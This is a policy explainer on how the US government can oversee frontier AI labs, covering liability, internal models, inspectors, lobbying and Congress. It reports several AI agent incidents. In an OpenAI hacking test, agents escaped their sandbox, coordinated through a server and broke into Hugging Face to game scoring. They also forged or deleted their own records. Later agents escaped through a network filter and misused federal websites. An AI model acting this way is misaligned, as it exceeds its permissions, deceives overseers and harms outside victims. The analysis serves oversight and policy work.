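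The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act nationally against unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

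The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It typically negotiates an order that lasts 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Some orders have covered AI models themselves. In 2021, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face-recognition algorithms built with photos that users had not properly agreed to share. Having to delete a frontier model would be devastating for a lab, but the precedents concern misused data, while the current investigation reportedly concerns safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, which made it less independent of the president and gives a lab on bad terms with the White House reason to worry.

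### When does the threat of paying make a lab careful?

Liability is meant to make companies take precautions before anything goes wrong. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes should buy any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected cost is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $6 million a year is worth buying. Officials don't have to know which safeguard is best, so liability is attractive when the company understands its technology better than the government does.

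Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed the company's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March. If it faced a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $500 million a year. But the company could lose at most its own value, so its expected loss would be only about $85 million a year. It would have no financial reason to buy a $200 million safeguard, even though the safeguard would be well worth the money to everyone else.

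Insurance normally encourages care because insurers charge careless customers more. But in an amended filing for its share offering on November 10, Anthropic warned investors about "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident". According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic admits in the filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover that harm.

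That warning was a product of securities law, which requires a company selling shares to the public to describe its main risks and lets investors sue if it leaves out something important. Anthropic had talked about catastrophe for years, so the new information was about who could pay for the damage. The law doesn't require the company to reduce the risk, but the admission may help people suing it.

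Harm spread thinly across many victims is another problem. If escaped AI agents force a million businesses to spend $200 each on security, the total is $200 million, but none of them has much reason to sue alone. A class action or a suit by an attorney general on behalf of the public can help.

Proving a claim can be even harder. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may not know which model the attackers used, and the developer will argue that the attackers would have succeeded without it. If the model is open-weight, the developer may have no record of its use. Even when the hospital can identify the model, the evidence of what the developer knew is on the developer's own servers.

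Companies owe little in ordinary damages for near misses. The Hugging Face intruders reached five customer datasets, so those damages would be tiny compared with the harm the episode suggested was possible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages in such cases, to charge the company for the larger disaster it risked. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. If the break-in had done $5 million in damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $45 million, which OpenAI earns in about ten hours.

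Weil also favours compulsory insurance. Congress faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any plant, up to a cap. A similar shared fund for AI would give each lab a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety, but the public would bear the costs above the cap in the worst accidents.

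## Does any tool reach work inside the labs?

Lawsuits usually follow harm, and most of the government's other tools apply when a company sells, ships or releases a model. Labs let their own staff use a model before customers can, so by then it may have been in use for months. Some models never leave the company. Staff use these internal models to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. By the time an official examines a model at release, it has already started to affect the pace of development.

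Internal models can also be riskier than public ones, because developers sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the gap between the best internal models and the public ones to grow. Some problems appear only when staff start using a model. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it paused access to a model after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed.

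### How much of the research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may give Claude too much credit. Who "led" a piece of work is also a matter of judgement when a person chose the problem and checked the result. Outsiders can't redo the ratings without the company's internal records.

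Claude's 26 percent share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If that share took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for chips. In its August risk report, Anthropic called the research significantly faster but put the speed-up at less than double, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

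Another of Anthropic's internal experiments compared Claude's choice of what to do next with a human's judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. The two matched 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The trend is more convincing than the exact figure. Even if Claude led only half as much of the research in August as Anthropic estimated, its share would still have risen from almost none to more than a tenth in six months.

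### A hacking test that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent (a copy of a model working on its own with a computer) had to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

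Agents that got stuck discovered they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied them with software. They exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, found login credentials that people had left exposed, and broke into Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

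The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they predicted a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check the records, so the attack gained them nothing.

On July 8, agents in the test got onto the internet. The same day, Axios reported that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for its public launch. An internal research model caused most of the damage, and review before release would not have covered that model because OpenAI never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 also took part, without the protections on the public version.

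OpenAI gives most of these dates in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who outside OpenAI learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the software server; an internal team notices some of this around the same time | Nobody, as far as is known |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to the hacking test; the on-call team advises that it need not stop | Nobody, as far as is known |
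| July 5–6 | Staff take the compromised server offline | The server software's maker, about one flaw |
| July 7–8 | Testing resumes; agents get back onto the internet | Nobody, as far as is known |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | Law enforcement and the public |
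| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and then goes public | Everyone |

### What officials knew and could order

When Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on July 16, it said it had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says it realised it was responsible on July 20. Two people told Reuters that the company realised on July 16, after reading Hugging Face's post, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. On both accounts, law enforcement heard about the attack before OpenAI knew of its own role.

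It is less clear when OpenAI told officials. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but it gives no date. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to a Reuters report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

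Even if officials had known everything, no statute would have let them order OpenAI to stop testing, lock up the model or let investigators in. The FBI could investigate, but federal hacking law generally requires intent to break in, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Commerce Department could have demanded records under the Defense Production Act. It could also have tried to use export law to keep OpenAI's foreign employees away from the research model, as its June order did at Anthropic for two weeks. That order seems to be the closest any federal action has come to controlling internal use, but a similar one would have left OpenAI's American staff free to run the same test again.

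Officials had some informal leverage. OpenAI was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), and Altman was in Washington in late July to press for a quick launch. The White House could have asked for a full account of the break-in first. It is not publicly known whether it did. Axios later learned that the framework the White House showed companies in early August had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

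### Who decided on OpenAI's pauses?

OpenAI slowed its own research in 2026 more than any official is known to have slowed it. On July 25 it stopped all work on the research model behind the attack. On August 18 it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

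OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the changes: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model at that level, so the company was partly following its own rule. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

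The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to September 25, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days.

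Hours before that decision became public, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. Some had found developer keys for Education Department data, and others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies, and the government seems to have depended on the company to learn what had happened, even though its own websites were involved.

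There is no public evidence that officials asked for either pause, whereas a request from them did delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI's August statement doesn't mention the government, and its September explanation was about a technical fault. Trump told reporters that week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". Political pressure may still have made stopping more attractive, because lawmakers had been urging the labs to slow down and OpenAI wanted official goodwill for Astra.

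Officials also had no clear right to check that OpenAI had stopped, or that it had fixed the problem before it restarted. The lack of such a right would matter more if several labs agreed to slow down together, because competitors would have little reason to trust a pause that no outsider could check. Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that such a pause should be verifiable, according to The Decoder.

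### Which duties cover internal use?

California's SB 53 appears to be the only American frontier AI law in force that covers internal use. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services, large developers must send the office periodic summaries of "any assessments" they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models, so a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum standards gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less carefully.

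The state's incident-reporting requirement did not help either. Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency services office, told a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The attack could have counted only under the law's deception provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

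When Arnold and Llerena analysed the law in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that the agents had. Agents had researched how to forge or delete their own records, and about 7 percent of the records examined contained steps an agent had successfully faked. The deception part of the test now looks easier to meet, but the state would still have to show that the incident demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

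Companies also decide how far their legal commitments extend. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law. The framework applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes more commitments about models in development, but a state may find it harder to enforce.

The European Union requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, though it isn't obvious that this would include a research model nobody planned to sell. Arnold and Llerena point out that EU law lets officials share such information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the US government could learn about an incident at an American lab from the EU.

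### Six days on the premises

The most detailed outside account of the attack exists because OpenAI invited three people in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 agent records, including the agents' private reasoning.

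OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigators could examine. This scope excluded the earlier escapes during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting choices partly to keep good relations with companies and to avoid discouraging other labs from inviting investigators.

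The original plan was for a two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They learned only on the last visit that a name they had taken for a phase of the agents' project belonged to an agent. After a single short visit, they would have understood less about who was organising the attack.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report also shows what outside reviewers can learn from access to unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".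 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A government that read only the published report would have missed that. Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the examples, but it could have declined. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* likewise points out that what policymakers learn about the July attack depends on voluntary disclosure.

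### What would a resident inspector need?

Some industries have government inspectors on site all the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two at each operating nuclear plant, and the owner must give them an office and immediate access. Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest banks.

An inspector at OpenAI might have had two weeks to act, because staff traced suspicious network activity to the hacking test on June 27 and the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. But OpenAI's responders had the same alert and let the test continue, and its security leaders didn't know what another team had seen in May. An inspector would have helped only if they had collected warnings from different teams or had a duty to report them to someone more cautious.

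The government would probably need a new law to gain the right to enter AI labs. Nuclear plants and banks accept inspectors as a condition of their licences or charters, which AI labs don't have. The Supreme Court has allowed routine inspections without a warrant only in a few closely regulated industries, and in 2015 it counted four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. A lab could argue that AI development isn't such an industry. Congress could address this by letting companies contest an inspection before a judge first, or officials could make access a term of a contract that a lab wants.

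Inspectors would then need to find the relevant evidence, which in a lab is mostly in logs that are far too long for people to read. The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, so the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing, which is more than IFP's estimate of what a technical employee costs the government in a year.

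Placing eight inspectors at each of five labs would cost about $14 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 per inspector, excluding computing costs. That is nearly CAISI's whole budget. A cheaper form of continuous access would be to send officials the labs' own alerts. OpenAI's new system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff should then pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. A law could require the most serious alerts to go to CAISI at the same time. Officials would have to trust the company's definition of serious, and CAISI would need someone on duty at all hours who could understand the alerts.

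The government also has to act on what its inspectors find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it but had not made it fix the problems in time. An inspector who could only write reports might do no better at a lab. The authority to stop a training run for a few days would be a much stronger power, which the FRONTIER Act would reserve for imminent catastrophes.

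### Trade secrets, spies and skill

Labs have good reason to worry that inspectors could expose their secrets. An inspector who watched training runs at OpenAI would learn which methods work, and could later take a job at Google for several times the pay. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets, and Congress could add a waiting period before inspectors join a competitor. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some of their reports, which would protect them better but would also hide which lab had a problem.

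Inspectors could create new security risks too. Their accounts would be another way into a lab's network, and a government file of every lab's weaknesses would be an obvious target for hackers. In 2015 the federal personnel office admitted that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reading records on the lab's premises and never handling the model's weights, which they don't need to investigate most incidents.

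The shortage of skill is harder to fix. OpenAI's staff built the test and still misjudged the warnings, so a newly hired official would probably have misjudged them too. Private evaluators have more of the necessary expertise, and the government could hire them, but they depend on the labs for access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including checking whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months. A public inspector with a legal right to stay that long wouldn't have to worry about losing future access.

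Labs would also want to know who the inspectors answered to, because officials with continuous access would see a company's unreleased products, internal arguments and mistakes. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech, so the company could reasonably refuse to share all of that with an office under the president's direct control. An independent agency with a narrow mandate would be easier to accept, though presidents have lately been dismissing the leaders of such agencies too.

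## What power do the labs hold over the government?

Labs can offer or refuse to let inspectors in. They also sell models that the military and intelligence agencies use, and they know more than officials about what those models can do. Their growth supports an investment boom that any president would like to keep going, and they spend heavily on lobbying and elections. All of this could make officials hesitate to use their powers.

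### Can agencies do without one lab?

Agencies want frontier models most urgently for cybersecurity, because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. Axios reported that in May 2026, two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the blacklisting and use the company's new models.

Anthropic's advantage was short-lived. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's abilities within about four weeks of Mythos's announcement, according to the same report. A lab that withholds its best model can therefore hold an agency back for weeks or months, but probably not for years unless its competitors withhold theirs too.

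Even after an agency finds an equally good model, switching suppliers takes time. Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Claude, the best public clue to how long officials thought they needed. A new model needs security approval before it can run on a classified network, and staff have to retest the tools they built around the old one. Agencies can shorten the process by keeping a second supplier ready, as the Pentagon could with its four contracts. Low prices make the difficulty of switching easier to overlook. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered their models to federal agencies for $1 in 2025, and an agency can come to rely on a product long before it has to pay a normal price.

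No leading lab has publicly threatened to stop supplying the government. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A lab that made such a threat might face an order under the Defense Production Act, which works best when officials want a product that already exists. A lab can more safely withhold things that are hard to compel, such as extra help from its engineers or a frank account of a model's weaknesses.

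### Learning from the companies they oversee

Officials need those frank accounts because they have few experts of their own. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in June that the Trump administration had done "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). CAISI had already tested several models, so his complaint is too harsh, but the office is very small.

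In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon reportedly gave the warning and Anthropic gave the reassurance. Both companies had money at stake. Officials say they also did their own evaluation, but they have not published it. A company can influence a decision like this without lying, by describing a flaw as alarming or minor, and officials without their own tests will struggle to tell which description is right.

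People also move between the labs and the government. Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, worked between Trump's two terms at Scale AI, which prepares training data for labs. Hiring from industry brings the government skills it could not otherwise afford. But an official who hopes to work at a lab has a reason not to anger it, and a few departures can badly weaken an office as small as CAISI. There is no public evidence that any of these three did a lab a favour.

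### How much of the economy depends on the boom?

Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of American GDP. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to estimate what difference this makes. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, calculates that by the third quarter of 2026 the spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But he assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output:

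1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3% of GDP

The stock market boom has also made people richer and more willing to spend. With that effect included, Furman estimates that AI has raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

Other analysts estimate that AI has contributed more to growth. Edwards (2026) reports in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks* that Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed a third of American growth to AI spending and rising technology shares. With growth at 2.2 percent, that is about 0.7 percentage points in one year, more than Furman finds over roughly two years. In Furman's simulation, the Fed responds to the boom with higher interest rates, which discourage other investment. He warns that his result comes from just one model.

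The labs' leverage depends more on what would happen if the boom ended. In Furman's model, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which is "nothing resembling a recession". A law that only delayed some releases should reduce growth much less. If these estimates are right, a company that said safety rules would wreck the economy would be exaggerating.

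Share prices probably give the labs more leverage, because they can fall on the day a president announces a policy. Furman attributes about 40 percent of the rise in the American stock market's value since ChatGPT came out to seven companies. But he describes them as AI buildout stocks, so a president could probably punish a single lab without damaging the whole market much.

This leverage may grow. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres will need investment of up to 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032, with more of it coming from debt. If lenders were heavily exposed, officials would have to worry about a financial crisis as well as slower growth. But ordinary businesses could still manage without AI fairly easily. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that most firms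 use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far.

### Lobbyists and campaign groups

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, almost double its previous rate, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple its previous rate. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. The figures come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which relays the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

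These are small sums for such large companies. OpenAI spent about as much on six months of lobbying as it now earns in half an hour.

The industry has put far more money into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. Most of the known spending went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

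Two networks of super PACs take opposing positions on AI regulation. Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife also made large donations. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Each network has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

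The two networks didn't necessarily use their advertisements to persuade voters of their views on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

### Did the money work?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The table shows some of the races that tested their influence, using figures from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

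| Contest | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (White counts $4.1 million in AI money) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost the general election |
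| Colorado's 8th District, House | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District, House | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

Neither network could reliably get the result it wanted through spending. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future in the Bores race, but its candidate still lost. Bores had helped write New York's RAISE Act, so Leading the Future could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

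The results are a poor test of whether AI money puts voters off, because 2026 was a terrible year for Republicans. Graham might have lost regardless of who paid for her advertisements. Overall win rates aren't much help either, because Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, which inflates a group's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect for the main cryptocurrency network, which won all 74 races in which it backed a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

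A super PAC can still influence Congress if members fear that it will spend against them, but that fear has probably weakened. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, after raising more than $140 million with its affiliates by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

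### When chief executives ask for rules

In September 2026, Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight of AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, suggested that Congress was unlikely to act on AI when it had not even passed a budget.

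On September 29, Trump hosted a lunch for Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. The White House then released a voluntary safety pact that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The pact said that turning its steps into law might make sense "over time". Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

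On the same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill with enforceable standards by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave officials too much authority and that federal standards must also address the patchwork of state laws (Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026)). Two weeks after the executives had asked for regulation, the industry had a pledge instead.

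The labs may have meant what they said. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, while a law that binds everyone lets it be careful with less risk of that. Anthropic's behaviour fits this explanation best, since the company pays for campaigns in favour of stronger safeguards and supports letting the government block a dangerous model. The events of June also gave every lab a practical reason to want written rules. PYMNTS reports that Paul Lekas, of a trade association that represents some of the leading AI companies, said there was a "real need for a formal process".

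A more cynical explanation is that the companies want rules that suit them. OpenAI's chief executive asked for oversight while its president was donating to the main campaign against strict regulation. The donations were personal, but it is hard to believe the two men's aims were unrelated. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get regulations that would favour it. Companies preparing to sell shares also have a strong interest in looking responsible without delaying products. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether anyone should trust firms heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" to regulate themselves.

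A company's support for a specific rule that would burden it is better evidence than a speech in favour of regulation, which fits both explanations. Anthropic's support for a law that could block its own models is therefore strong evidence. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois law is weaker evidence, because the company was already doing much of what the law required. Most labs probably want binding rules, as long as those rules are predictable and apply to their competitors, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

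### Voters and the new Congress

Americans favour AI regulation by a wide margin. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent supported AI safety rules even if they slowed development, according to NOTUS. Nine percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Brad Carson, who founded Public First, told NOTUS that his side had "$50 million and 85% of the public sentiment", while the other side had $100 million and 15 percent.

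Broad support doesn't mean that people vote on the issue. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide most votes in November, except in some local races and ballot measures. Public opinion has had its clearest effect on data centre construction. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, though many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than dangerous models. The morning after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary halts could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

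Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. By mid-November they had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale, with a few races undecided. They are about five votes short of the 60 they normally need to pass a bill in the Senate. To override a veto, they would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

Several powers don't depend on the president's signature:

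- Committees can hold hearings and subpoena documents and witnesses. WilmerHale expects them to ask how companies test their models, how the Commerce Department decides on chip exports, and whether companies donated to Trump's White House ballroom.
- Congress can refuse to fund a programme. It could, for example, insist on publication of the secret review framework before it pays for the review.
- The Senate can reject nominees, including those who would run the Bureau of Industry and Security.

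Congressional subpoenas will probably work better against labs than against officials. A company can't claim executive privilege, and hiding safety records while selling shares to the public would look bad. If an official refuses to testify, Congress usually has to either ask Trump's Justice Department to prosecute or start a slow civil case itself.

Congress can withhold money on its own, but to give CAISI more, it needs either Trump's signature on a spending bill or enough votes to override his veto. Hearings could inform officials and embarrass a lab into changing course, but they could not require a test or stop a release.

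Hashim expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it. That seems optimistic, given what Trump said in September. Trahan (2026), the FRONTIER Act's cosponsor, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver. The most realistic route may be to attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump needs. Another serious accident would also make a law more likely. Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

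### Does competition between labs help the government?

Competition makes any one lab easier to replace. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The ban would have been much more dangerous if Anthropic had been the only supplier. Competition also divides the industry's political money, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic have been funding opposing campaigns. Officials can also learn about one company's problems from a rival that wants it held back, although they should be wary of the rival's motive.

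Competition among the labs is much less helpful to a government that wants to slow development. Each lab can argue that if it waits, a less careful competitor will take its customers, and this may happen if officials restrain only one lab. The labs could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law can forbid such agreements between competitors. The labs have been raising the antitrust issue in Washington, according to Gold, and they might need the government's permission to coordinate a pause.

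Rivalry between the labs gives officials more influence over contract terms and release dates than over the pace of research. That could change if officials applied the same rule to every lab at once, because each company would then want the government to catch any competitor that broke it.
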